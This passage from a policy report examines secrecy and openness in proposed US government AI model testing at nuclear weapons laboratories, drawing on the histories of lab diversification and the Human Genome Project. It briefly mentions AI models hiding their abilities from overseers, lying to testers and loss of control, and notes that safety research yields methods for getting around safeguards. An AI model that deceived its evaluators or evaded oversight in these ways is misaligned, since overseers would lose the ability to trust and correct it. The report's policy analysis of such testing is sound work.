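A Senate bill would go much further than either president has. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's weights, code and training data. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

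The tests would be classified. Each developer would receive a formal report on its model, and Congress would receive a plan for federal oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates that summarise what the tests found. The bill allows independent assessors "to the extent feasible", but their work would be classified too. The bill has no provision for releasing results to the public.

Yet the bill lists a wider range of dangers than the June order does. They include loss of control, models that hide their abilities from their overseers, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties", which was not the main subject of any of the eight weapons-laboratory publications sampled earlier. The bill would therefore do well on the first test of bending, the research agenda, but badly on the second, openness. Even an experiment on deceptive models, which the born-secret doctrine hardly covers, would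 be secret because Congress had put it in a classified programme.

The bill does not name a laboratory. The energy secretary could place the tests at Oak Ridge or Livermore, though the weapons laboratories already have the cleared staff and secure computers.

The newest proposal, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, would direct NNSA to establish an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program", according to the American Institute of Physics' record of bills (AIP, 2026). The bill would give a permanent legal basis to the kind of testing that NNSA did with Anthropic by agreement. Its stated purpose covers only nuclear evaluation, so it offers little to researchers who study deception or interpretability.

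| Measure | Who would test | Status | Who would see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Safety institute, NSA and NNSA, each for different risks | Signed by Biden; present force unclear | The president and agencies; no general duty to publish |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Introduced and sent to the Senate commerce committee | Developers and Congress; no public release required |
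| ATOMIC bill, July 2026 | NNSA | Introduced in the House on 27 July, with one Democratic co-sponsor | Not covered by its stated purpose |

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the House and Senate pass them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and the new Congress might change the publication rules.

### How much secrecy do the tests need?

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A public report that a certain model can break into a certain make of industrial controller would show criminals which model to use and what to attack. The NSA may also know of software flaws that nobody outside the government has found, and a test built on them could show how a model handles an unfamiliar target. A civilian office that published its test questions could not use those flaws.

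Secrecy also keeps a test useful. Generous and colleagues worry that later models would learn detection methods in training, and the same concern applies to test questions. This is a reason to hide the questions, but that doesn't require classification, since universities also keep test questions private. It is an even weaker reason to hide the final result.

In a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in models they might adopt. Outside researchers can also build on published tests and correct them, which matters in a young field where an error in a test can pass unnoticed for months.

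Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objects to the choice of agency. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight of frontier models to civilians. She said in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that such work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also objects to the secrecy and called the unpublished framework "de facto licensing". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

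The NSA tests models for dangerous cyber abilities that it could also use itself, which is a further reason for care. Its deputy director wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and NSPM-11 tells the security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. If a model under review finds an unknown flaw in common software, officials can have the software's maker fix it, or they can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The June order favours repair in one respect, by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes. It also calls for limits on how the government may use the models it examines, but those limits are in the framework that outsiders have not been able to read.

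Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the detailed cyber tests classified while giving developers a public standard, based on computing power or ability, for judging whether to expect a review. Officials could treat results similarly, publishing the date of each model's test, the kinds of attack it covered, a broad rating and whether the company fixed the problems, while keeping the tasks and the software flaws secret. A hostile reader would learn something from the rating, but probably little more than he could learn by trying the model after its release.

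Tests for deception and loss of control would need even less protection, because knowing how often a model lied to its testers doesn't give an attacker a weapon. S. 2938 could still keep that information from the people who have to decide whether to trust the model.

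## What became of the laboratories' attempts to diversify after the Cold War?

The weapons laboratories have twice tried to build large programmes outside weapons work, on energy in the 1970s and with private industry in the 1990s. Both grew quickly and then shrank. If weapons work displaced them, a public AI safety programme would face the same danger now, when NNSA is busier than at any time since the Cold War. If they failed because nobody kept paying for them, who funds an AI safety programme may matter more than who hosts it.

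### Energy research in the 1970s

President Nixon cut weapons research as the Vietnam War wound down, and Sandia laid off staff for the first time in its history. Then the oil embargo of 1973–74 created demand for other research. President Carter, who took office in 1977, funded the laboratories' work on solar power, energy conservation, cleaner coal and synthetic fuels. President Reagan cut much of this energy research in the 1980s and began a military buildup. Weapons and Pentagon funding grew by more than the laboratories' total funding did in that decade, because energy funding fell.

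The table shows the swing, using figures from *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. "Defence" here means the Department of Energy's weapons account plus work for the Department of Defense.

| Defence / other share of budget | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 (approximate) | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 70% / 30% |
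| Late 1980s | 78% / 22% (1987) | 76% / 24% (1988) | 87% / 13% (1989) |
| 1993 | 71% / 29% | 67% / 33% | 78% / 22% |

### A purpose in doubt

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new warheads and tested the designs by exploding them, mostly under the Nevada desert. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the last American nuclear test took place in September 1992, and by 1993 nobody was designing a new weapon. It was no longer obvious why the country needed two rival design laboratories.

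Politicians and advisers made incompatible proposals for the laboratories' future. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, proposed in 1992 to gather nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos and make Livermore a civilian laboratory for critical technologies. A task force advising the energy secretary wanted all three laboratories to concentrate on nuclear defence and shrink as far as necessary. The Council on Competitiveness, a private group of business, labour and university leaders, suggested spending 10% of the laboratories' budgets on joint projects with industry and stopping after a few years if the projects didn't work.

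After inflation, the three laboratories' combined budget was still almost the same in 1993 as in 1988, and the weapons account supplied 58% of it, up from 56%. But the Office of Technology Assessment's detailed figures show that the laboratories were spending that money differently.

| Share of the three laboratories' combined budget | 1988 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research, development and testing | 37% | 26% |
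| Cleaning up waste from weapons work | 1% | 11% |
| Joint projects with industry | 0% | 2% |
| Other work paid for by the weapons account | 18% | 18% |
| Everything outside the weapons account | 44% | 42% |

Weapons research lost more than a quarter of its share, even though the weapons account's total alone suggested that the laboratories were becoming slightly more military. Cleanup accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the account's increase.

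Cleanup was a large job, but it gave the laboratories little reason to keep thousands of physicists. Their leaders instead offered to help American companies compete with Japan and Europe. In 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles* described the laboratories as desperate to preserve their budgets and marketing their skills in everything from supercomputers to chip-making. Los Alamos listed among its strengths traffic simulation and neural networks, the technique behind today's AI.

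### Research agreements with industry

A 1989 law let the contractors that run the laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which scientists from a laboratory and a company work on a problem that interests both. A carmaker that wants a lighter alloy, for example, might send two engineers and some samples to Sandia, while the government pays Sandia's metallurgists. The company may also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The partners agree in advance who will own any inventions; normally the inventor keeps ownership and the other partner gets a licence. The work has to fit the laboratory's mission, and the partners can keep the results confidential for up to five years. An AI company that signed a CRADA for safety research could therefore keep results secret for commercial reasons, even if the project involved no weapons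 information.

Congress got the agreements started by reserving part of the weapons research budget for them. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) covers what happened next. The table totals the report's figures for the three laboratories, and its last row also includes the weapons factories.

| Fiscal year | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agreements | 105 | 576 | 358 | 298 |
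| New agreements signed that year | 82 | 200 | 87 | 53 |
| Department of Energy money for the agreements | $16 million | $194 million | $62 million | $21 million |
| Weapons money reserved for partnerships | $49 million | $214 million | $56 million | $0 |

Even at its peak this was a small program, worth about 6% of the three laboratories' 1993 budget. Congress and the department more than halved the reserved money in 1996 and had ended it by 2001. Program managers were supposed to pay for useful agreements out of their ordinary research budgets, but they mostly didn't. The laboratories told many companies to cover the full cost or lose the project, and Sandia ended 18 agreements early in fiscal year 2000.

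Secrecy also slowed the work. The Department of Energy insisted on approving agreements centrally, partly because of what officials described to GAO in 1994 as a tradition of keeping outsiders away from secret weapons technology. An agreement between one company and one laboratory took about seven and a half months to arrange. The department had mostly fixed these delays by 2002, but the agreements were disappearing anyway, so bureaucracy can't be the main reason for the decline.

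The laboratories kept a good deal of industrial business after the subsidy ended, but they had less say in what they studied. Sandia's Work for Others contracts with customers outside the federal government rose from six in 1992 to 400 in 2001. These contracts differ from the subsidized research in that the customer defines the task and usually owns the inventions, and the laboratory's scientists rarely work alongside the customer's.

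### The Galvin task force

By then an outside panel had argued that helping industry was the wrong mission for the laboratories. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, had asked Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, to lead a review of the department's laboratories with a panel of 23 members, mainly business executives and academic scientists. In February 1995 the panel opposed the administration's plan to push the laboratories into industrial partnerships, Physics Today reported.

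The panel found that the laboratories rarely had a technology that was both vital to an industry and unavailable elsewhere. Many companies took part for the government's share of the money. The panel also argued that developing useful products requires constant contact with customers, which is difficult at a guarded weapons site. It thought the laboratories were scrambling for new missions while important work remained in their old missions of national security, energy, the environment and the basic science behind them.

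Galvin's panel would have let the weapons laboratories continue non-nuclear research if a customer paid for it, it covered its share of the overhead, and it grew out of weapons research. A public AI safety programme could meet the first two conditions. The third would be harder to meet, at least for a study of whether chatbots deceive their users.

Two recommendations threatened the laboratories more directly. Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven warhead types then in the stockpile, and the panel wanted it to transfer its weapons design work to Los Alamos over about five years. The panel also thought government management had become too intrusive, and wanted nonprofit corporations to run the laboratories with more independence from the department. Its members disagreed about whether this second change should apply to the weapons laboratories.

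Few people in power wanted the corporations. According to AIP, none of the ten laboratory directors at a congressional hearing embraced the idea, and no committee member was ready to adopt it. House members introduced their own bills, three of which aimed to close, merge or shrink laboratories, but none became law. The department replied in *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1997, that the various proposals attacked the wrong problems or were unlikely to succeed. It promised to manage the existing system better and listed national security as the principal mission of all three weapons laboratories.

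The advice against industrial work had more effect, or at least was better timed. Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, and many of them saw joint research as a subsidy to companies that could pay for it themselves. In 1996, at Congress's direction, the department abolished its office for promoting technology transfer. The opposition was to this kind of spending, and would have existed even if the laboratories had never worked on weapons.

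### How the test ban rescued the weapons budget

The department began developing its stockpile stewardship programme around 1993, in response to the moratorium on nuclear testing. The programme soon became politically essential. When Clinton (1995) announced in August that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, he called a safe and reliable stockpile a "supreme national interest" and said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain one without testing.

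A president who wanted the test ban needed the laboratories to vouch for the weapons, so they had a strong claim on his support. Six weeks later Clinton declared the "continued vitality of all three" essential, AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) reports. That decision overrode the Galvin panel's advice on Livermore. The end of testing had become the main argument for keeping the weapons designers, though it had seemed to leave them with little to do.

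Annual spending on weapons activities across the whole complex, including the factories, rose from roughly $3.2 billion in fiscal year 1995 to roughly $4.4 billion in 1999. The money paid for new X-ray machines, the giant laser at Livermore and a series of supercomputers, starting with ASCI Red at Sandia, the first machine to perform a trillion calculations per second. The computers that now make the laboratories attractive to AI researchers are successors to ASCI Red.

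Weapons funding grew while the laboratories' total budget did not. Their combined planned budget for 1998 was $3.5 billion, slightly less than in 1993 after adjusting for inflation. Civilian projects are most likely to lose staff in that situation.

### Why Congress created the NNSA

In 1999 allegations that China had obtained American warhead secrets, possibly from Los Alamos, turned the laboratories' management into a scandal. Clinton pointed out in *Statement Announcing a Review of Security* that he had already increased the Energy Department's counterintelligence budget from $2 million to $31 million. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* blamed decades of neglect by the department. The president's own intelligence advisers, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, concluded that the department could not reform itself.

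Congress responded that autumn by creating the NNSA to run the weapons programmes, and the agency opened in March 2000. Since then the Office of Science has had to buy research at Livermore from a laboratory that another part of the department oversees. The new arrangement made the weapons mission's control more formal, but it cannot explain why the industry agreements declined, because most of the money reserved for them had gone before the agency existed. However, the NNSA showed little interest in reviving them. GAO later found that the agency had not carried out a pilot programme meant to build technology partnerships around its sites.

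### New customers after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the laboratories lasting customers. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year and allowed it to commission work from the national laboratories. Livermore and Los Alamos had already developed a system for detecting dangerous germs in the air and operated it at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The new department used the same approach in BioWatch, its network of air samplers in American cities. Intelligence agencies also wanted more help on terrorism and foreign weapons programmes. In 2010 the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence set up a joint council to plan their long-term use of the laboratories.

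Some civilian work was put to a new use this way. In the 1990s, largely for the Department of Transportation, Los Alamos built TRANSIMS, a traffic simulator that modelled the daily journeys of every person in a city. Because the simulated people met one another, researchers could also use the model to study infection. They modelled a smallpox attack on Portland, Oregon, and published the method in *Nature* in 2004. A security sponsor had changed the use of a civilian tool, which counts as bending in this report's sense. Yet the work stayed open, and the same kind of model later helped health officials plan for influenza.

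The laboratories eventually diversified away from warheads, but mostly by working for other security agencies. These agencies were easier customers than carmakers because they expected secrecy, their staff had clearances, and their budgets did not depend on whether Congress approved of helping private companies.

### Did weapons work push civilian work out?

If weapons work crowds out civilian work, civilian programmes should shrink when the weapons budget grows, even if their sponsors still want to fund them, and they should do worse at weapons laboratories than elsewhere. If the cause is instead a lack of lasting sponsors, civilian programmes should shrink wherever sponsors withdraw, but survive alongside a growing weapons programme if their sponsors keep funding them.

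Crowding out does not explain the late 1970s well. Weapons spending at the laboratories was already rising under Carter, and energy research grew at the same time because the president wanted both. The Reagan years are consistent with either crowding out or a change in federal priorities, since the government increased weapons spending and cut energy research together.

The weapons laboratories can be better compared with the Office of Science laboratories in the 1990s, when both had industry agreements. From 1996 to 2001, active agreements fell by 48% at the weapons laboratories, from 570 to 298, and by 47% at the six Office of Science laboratories that GAO surveyed, from 450 to 240. (GAO's text gives a fall of more than 60% for the weapons laboratories, but this doesn't match its own counts.) These six laboratories had also lost most of their reserved money. Their managers reported that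 programme officials doubted the partnerships served basic science and were as reluctant as the weapons officials, who had similar doubts about the benefit to the stockpile.

By 2000 the weapons laboratories had already lost 45% of their agreements, while the Office of Science laboratories had lost only 8%. Much of that gap comes from Oak Ridge, which kept adding agreements until 2000 and then lost more than two-thirds of them in a year. Excluding Oak Ridge, the Office of Science laboratories had lost 35% by 2000. The remaining difference could reflect some extra pressure at the weapons laboratories, but it is too small to suggest that their agreements declined for entirely different reasons.

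Agreements did better where a sponsor had its own reason to want them. The department's energy efficiency programme, whose mission includes working with industry, more than doubled its spending on agreements between 1996 and 2001. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which gets most of its support from the programme, the number of agreements rose from 14 to 21. The programme's spending on agreements at Sandia rose from about $0.7 million in 1995 to $2.2 million in 2001, while weapons money for agreements there fell from $97 million to $5 million. The sums were small, but a weapons laboratory could keep civilian work when a sponsor outside the weapons programme continued to pay. Genome and climate work, which a civilian office backed, also outlasted the industry boom.

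Oak Ridge, which did not design weapons, had similar trouble diversifying earlier. From 1960 it tried to reinvent itself through work on desalination, civil defence, large-scale biology and environmental research. None of these fields had a sponsor as generous and patient as the Atomic Energy Commission, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment each ambitious programme shrank to a set of small projects. Other agencies already had laboratories in some of the fields, and when budgets tightened the biology work went back to the National Institutes of Health.

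On balance, the lack of a sponsor explains more of the decline than crowding out does. But crowding out played a part, because Congress had funded the industry agreements from the weapons budget. Weapons managers could otherwise have spent the money for a carmaker's alloy, for example, on stewardship. When Congress stopped reserving money for the agreements, the weapons budget was the only remaining source, and its managers decided which work to keep based on its value to the stockpile. The civilian programme could therefore shrink even if nobody on the weapons side opposed it.

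### What the record predicts for AI safety

If weapons work crowds out other research, an AI safety group would struggle now, while NNSA's workload and weapons budget are rising, even if it had its own secure annual funding. It would lose engineers to warhead programmes and wait longer for computers. Guaranteed staff and computer time might help, but moving the group to another laboratory would help more.

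The sponsor explanation instead predicts that an AI safety group could do well alongside a fast-growing weapons programme for as long as its sponsor stayed, but would collapse within a few years of the sponsor leaving, whether it was at Argonne or Livermore. The most likely cause would be an election or a shift in Congress's priorities. A large budget would offer little protection, since the money reserved for industry agreements grew elevenfold in four years and was gone six years later.

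The industry agreements are an imperfect guide to AI safety research. Companies could have paid for much of the earlier research themselves, but few private customers would pay to learn whether a government's AI systems are dangerous, so a public sponsor matters more for AI safety than it did for alloys. LDRD's three-year projects are too short for that role. An earmark inside NNSA's budget would repeat the arrangement that failed in the 1990s. The Commerce Department's testing centre has AI as its mission, but its entire budget of $10 million a year would pay for perhaps two dozen laboratory scientists. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could support hundreds for decades, and they would expect those scientists to work on the agencies' problems.

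## How did the Human Genome Project grow out of radiation research and become open science?

Between 1990 and 2003 the Human Genome Project sequenced nearly all human DNA and made the result freely available. Los Alamos and Livermore each led the mapping of one of the 24 human chromosomes, so a large civilian programme ran partly inside weapons laboratories. Unlike the industry agreements, it kept its sponsors to the end. The Department of Energy, which studied heredity because of the atomic bomb, produced the first government plan for the project.

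### Looking for mutations in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Radiation can alter the DNA in sperm and egg cells, and parents can pass these changes on to their children. Biologists showed in the 1920s that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies. So after 1945 the American government wanted to know whether the children of atomic bomb survivors carried more mutations than other children. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for much of this research, and the Department of Energy later took it over.

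The early studies looked for birth defects and altered proteins, and found no clear increase. This was limited reassurance, because such methods might detect a tripling of the mutation rate but would miss a much smaller rise. In December 1984 the department co-sponsored a meeting at Alta, a ski resort in Utah, to ask whether new ways of analysing DNA could detect smaller increases. Mortimer Mendelsohn of Livermore helped initiate it. *The Alta Summit, December 1984* (Cook-Deegan, 1989) lists 19 participants, who met for five days.

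Researchers faced a discouraging amount of DNA to examine. DNA is a chain of chemical units called base pairs, and the human genome has about three billion of them. James Neel, a geneticist who had long studied the survivors, estimated the normal rate at one new mutation per hundred million base pairs in each generation, or about 30 per genome. The parents had received an average dose of 43 rad, which scientists expected to raise the rate by roughly 30%. To detect that increase, researchers would have to examine 45 billion base pairs from the children and four to five times as many from the parents.

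At Neel's mutation rate, 45 billion base pairs would contain about 450 new mutations normally and 585 with the extra radiation, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But in 1986 the world's laboratories were adding only two million base pairs of sequence a year, according to *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Cook-Deegan's later book *The Gene Wars*. At that speed, sequencing the children's DNA alone would have taken more than 20,000 years.

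The group concluded that nobody could answer the question without an enormous programme. But several participants were inventing ways to handle very long pieces of DNA, and they left with new ideas. One participant, Michael Gough, was directing a report on mutations for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Charles DeLisi, the new head of health and environmental research at the Department of Energy, was reading a draft of that report in October 1985 when he thought of a project to sequence the whole genome.

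### What the weapons laboratories already had

DeLisi could build on work at Los Alamos and Livermore, which could already sort chromosomes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Their machines sent dyed chromosomes in single file past a laser, identified each one by its glow and steered the droplet carrying it into a tube. The two laboratories used the sorted chromosomes to build a library of DNA fragments, which were copied inside living cells and grouped by the chromosome they came from.

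Los Alamos also housed GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. The physicist Walter Goad, who had earlier worked on the hydrogen bomb, began collecting sequences there in 1979. In 1982 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, led the funding of a national version. The Los Alamos team's offer of open access helped it and its commercial partner win the contract over a rival group, which had an older collection but had restricted what users could do with its data. GenBank later moved to the National Library of Medicine and is still one of biology's main tools.

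So a weapons laboratory ran an open database despite secrecy elsewhere on the site. It probably helped that most of the data came from journals anyone could read.

### DeLisi's plan

In December 1985 DeLisi and his colleague David Smith asked the biologists at Los Alamos what they thought of sequencing the genome. The biologists replied with five enthusiastic pages, suggesting among other things that the project could reduce international tension. *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan's history based on interviews and the agencies' files, also describes Smith's prediction that critics would call the work drudgery and prefer to let small groups choose their own problems. DeLisi answered that biologists would have to do the drudgery anyway, and could either spread it over 30 years or finish it in 10.

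The two men set out to give the department's laboratories a new mission. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico had the same aim, and asked laboratory directors at a 1987 meeting what would happen "if peace breaks out". His support secured the Los Alamos programme.

Los Alamos convened a workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986, where scientists agreed that physical mapping should come first. To make a physical map, a laboratory cuts a chromosome into overlapping fragments, copies them and works out their order. A researcher who has traced a disease to one region can then take the right fragment out of a freezer instead of searching for it.

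By December the White House budget office had agreed to a four-year plan costing $95 million. The department's scientific advisers did not endorse the project and the department's leadership of it until the following April. In the meantime DeLisi moved $4.5 million from other work to get started. Only one of the advisory panel's 14 members came from a national laboratory, but at least seven later admitted that they had reservations about giving the department a free hand and had accepted the wording because NIH seemed unwilling to act.

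### What the biologists objected to

Biologists argued about the plan at a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate who supported the project, said it would cost about $3 billion, at a dollar per base pair. The geneticist David Botstein replied that the project could "indenture" young scientists to something like the Space Shuttle, and the audience applauded. Botstein is also widely quoted as calling the department's plan a programme for unemployed bomb makers.

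That joke was partly true, given what DeLisi and Domenici wanted. But the genome groups at Los Alamos and Livermore came largely from biology divisions that had studied radiation damage for years, and few of their members had designed a bomb.

Other critics doubted that the department was competent to lead. James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, said the idea was like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber. Bernard Davis complained in The Scientist that an administrator had started the programme, when one might have expected a committee of geneticists with a pressing need. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, dozens of scientists wrote letters opposing the project, many worried about "big science" and paying to sequence DNA with no known function.

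Few of these complaints concerned secrecy. The biologists feared for their grants and distrusted the department's judgement of biology. Walter Bodmer, the British geneticist who gave the opening address at Cold Spring Harbor, said the project had "no defense implications". He also defended its cost, arguing that even a third of the genome would help medicine, unlike a third of a journey to Mars, which would be useless.

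Supporters answered the other objections mostly by changing the plan. In July 1986 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, held a public forum at NIH. The resulting strategy, described in *The Odd Legacy of Howard Hughes*, another chapter of Cook-Deegan's book, was to make maps and improve the technology first, then decide how much to sequence. The project would also include genetic linkage maps, which use inheritance in families to locate disease genes and which the department had neglected. A National Research Council committee that included Botstein then examined the science. In February 1988 it recommended spending $200 million a year and studying simpler organisms alongside humans.

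*Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the early objections seriously misguided in retrospect, citing the biologist David Baltimore's estimate that sequencing would take a century. That is a little unfair to the critics, because they helped redesign the project that succeeded. They could do so only because the department had published a plan for them to criticize. A classified AI safety programme might have an equally bad first plan and no critics like Botstein to object to it.

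### How NIH took the lead

NIH had good grounds for claiming genome research. It counted $313 million in fiscal year 1987 grants that involved mapping or sequencing, though only $90 million was for work on humans and most of the grants had other purposes. Wyngaarden began asking Congress for dedicated genome money that spring. A survey by the biotechnology industry's trade association found that companies also wanted NIH in charge.

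Congress never formally chose between the agencies. By 1988 each had its own budget and supporters in Congress, and the Senate had voted 88 to 1 for a bill to coordinate them. To keep Congress from imposing a structure on them, the agencies signed an agreement to cooperate. That October Wyngaarden put James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's double helix, in charge of the NIH programme, which soon became the larger and more prominent partner.

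The table's figures for 1988 to 1990 come from Cook-Deegan, and those for 1991 come from *DOE's Genome Project Comes of Age* (Roberts, 1991). The department's figures for the first three years are the amounts it requested.

| Fiscal year | NIH | Department of Energy | Department's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $17.2 million | $12 million | 41% |
| 1989 | $28 million | $18 million | 39% |
| 1990 | $59.5 million | $28 million | 32% |
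| 1991 | $87 million | $47 million | 35% |

Through 2003, NIH budgeted a total of about $2.8 billion for the project, and the department budgeted about $1 billion, which was a little over a quarter of American public spending on it.

At first the agencies divided the work fairly strictly. The department concentrated on physical maps of human chromosomes, instruments and computing. NIH took most of the research on disease, and it alone was to study the genomes of yeast, mice and other organisms. David Galas, who took over the department's biology programmes in 1990, called this rigidity foolish and began to set up joint work. Oak Ridge, for example, had a large collection of mutant mice from decades of radiation experiments, and Galas wanted NIH's researchers to use it.

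### Mapping chromosomes at a weapons laboratory

Livermore mapped chromosome 19 and Los Alamos mapped chromosome 16. The weapons connection put Livermore at a disadvantage at the start. Although it already had a strong mapping group, in 1987 the department made Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory, a genome centre and left Livermore without that status for several years. Cook-Deegan writes that this was partly because the department's research office had less control over weapons laboratories, which answered mainly to the security side. Their different contracts also made patents and staff exchanges harder to arrange, and Berkeley was a more attractive place to recruit biologists.

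The choice turned out badly at first. Berkeley received about $3 million for its first year without an approved proposal or a site visit. Roberts reports that by 1991 its centre had about 30 staff instead of the planned 100 or more, and about 20 leading scientists had declined to direct it or failed to agree on terms. Meanwhile, the two weapons laboratories were mapping quickly. Having a civilian host did not guarantee good research, and a steady local team mattered more than who owned the site.

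The three laboratory centres received 70% of the department's genome money. Eric Lander, who directed an NIH centre at MIT, called that share "inimical to peer review". He said the laboratories did a good job, but perhaps not one worth $40 million. Galas promised that a centre that did poor work would lose its money. An AI safety programme could face Lander's complaint if a laboratory received its budget as an institution while universities had to compete for theirs.

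The department was also slower than NIH to study the harm its research might do. Employers and insurers could use genetic tests to turn people away, so Watson reserved part of NIH's genome budget, initially 3%, for ethical and social questions. At a Senate hearing in November 1989, Al Gore interrupted an official from the department to ask whether it had made a similar commitment. It had not, and Gore strongly suggested that it should. The department later funded such work, but only after its civilian partner and a senator had raised the issue. I know of no role the weapons laboratories played in raising it.

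### Bermuda and Walnut Creek

When the project moved from mapping to large-scale sequencing in the mid-1990s, the partners had to decide when to release the results. American policy allowed researchers to withhold data for up to six months. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the country's sequencing, hosted a meeting in Bermuda for the main sequencing groups and their funders. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had shared data freely while sequencing a nematode worm, persuaded the others to do the same with human DNA.

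Under the Bermuda principles, centres released every assembled stretch longer than about 1,000 base pairs automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and submitted finished sequence to the public databases at once. The data had to be free for anyone to use. Rapid release left centres no time to study their sequence privately or seek gene patents before outsiders saw it. Officials also had no time to review each batch, so the principles could work at a weapons laboratory only if the department had accepted in advance that the whole subject was safe to publish.

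In 1997 the department combined the sequencing work of Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley in the Joint Genome Institute. The University of California ran all three laboratories at the time, which must have made the merger easier. The institute's first director, Elbert Branscomb, came from Livermore and had been at Alta. In 1999 the institute opened a sequencing factory in a business park in Walnut Creek, California, mainly because one factory could run more machines at lower cost than three separate groups. The move also meant that visiting biologists no longer had to enter a weapons site.

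By April 2000 the department's researchers had draft sequences of chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, about 11% of the genome, according to OSTI, the department's office for scientific information.

### Did the research bend?

The Human Genome Project's research agenda moved beyond its nuclear sponsor's interests. A nuclear agency's interest in radiation started the project, and the laboratories' need for work helped to sell it, but the questions then moved towards medicine. Biologists had found the radiation argument unconvincing because sequencing a whole genome was an extravagant way to look for mutations. As the joint project was ending, the department turned partly back to its own missions, though not military ones. MIT Technology Review's *Sequence Sense* (2001) describes the department's next proposal, Genomes to Life, which would study microbes that could neutralise toxic waste or produce clean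 energy.

The project was very open, at least after 1996. Outsiders could check the Bermuda promise by looking at the databases each morning, and few academic projects of the time released data so fast. The use of the results also shows little bending toward national security. Livermore and Los Alamos applied their knowledge of DNA to detecting dangerous germs, but security agencies got the human sequence on the same day as everyone else.

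The Human Genome Project hardly tested whether the laboratories could report unwelcome findings, because no one had reason to object to the order of bases on chromosome 19. The radiation research it grew out of was a harder test. John Gofman set up Livermore's biomedical division in 1963 at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. A few years later, he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin concluded that if everyone received the radiation dose then permitted for the public, it could cause many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. The commission rejected their estimates. Both men said it retaliated by cutting their staff and funding, and Gofman left Livermore in 1973. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as weapons, so any pressure on them may not have come from the security mission alone. Still, a study showing that a government's AI system is dangerous would be more like Gofman's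 work than like a gene map.

### Why it stayed open, and what AI safety could copy

GenBank was open from 1982, and the laboratories were sharing their chromosome libraries before the genome project existed. The Bermuda principles and the Walnut Creek site came more than a decade later, so they can't have made the research open in the first place. They did make release faster and probably harder to reverse.

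The genome work was probably open mainly because of its subject. Weapons designers had no use for a map of chromosome 19, so nobody at Livermore had a reason to classify it or take over the team. AI safety research lacks this advantage, because analysts and weapons engineers want many of the same tools as safety researchers. Studies of deception in public models come closest to having it, but even their methods could interest an intelligence agency.

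Civilian money mattered almost as much. The department paid for genome work from its health research office, separately from the weapons budget. From 1988, NIH had a bigger budget, its own reviewers and close ties to the biologists who would use the data. If the department had tried to close its part of the project, NIH could have continued without it. Congress could give AI safety a similar partner, but it would have to build one because the Commerce Department's testing centre is far too small.

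Foreign participation would have made American secrecy ineffective as well as unpopular. The Business of Government's *Managing "Big Science"* lists scientists in six countries, and the British centre alone produced about a third of the sequence. That third would have stayed public even if the Americans had withheld their data. The British AI institute could play a similar role in research on models whose weights anyone can download. It would have less leverage over tests of an unreleased American model, because the company or the government could refuse it access.

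The release rule is the easiest feature to copy on paper, but it depended on DNA sequences being uniform enough to publish automatically overnight. Some AI safety results, such as scores and code from experiments on public models, could be released the same way. But safety research also produces working methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and someone has to judge whether to publish each one.

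A separate site would be simple to arrange, but its value depends on what the researchers need. The sequencing teams could move to a business park because their machines would run as well there as in a secure laboratory. Interpretability researchers could also move if they used public models and rented processors. Researchers testing what warhead information a model can produce would have to stay near the weapons designers.

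## How has open climate research fared inside Livermore?

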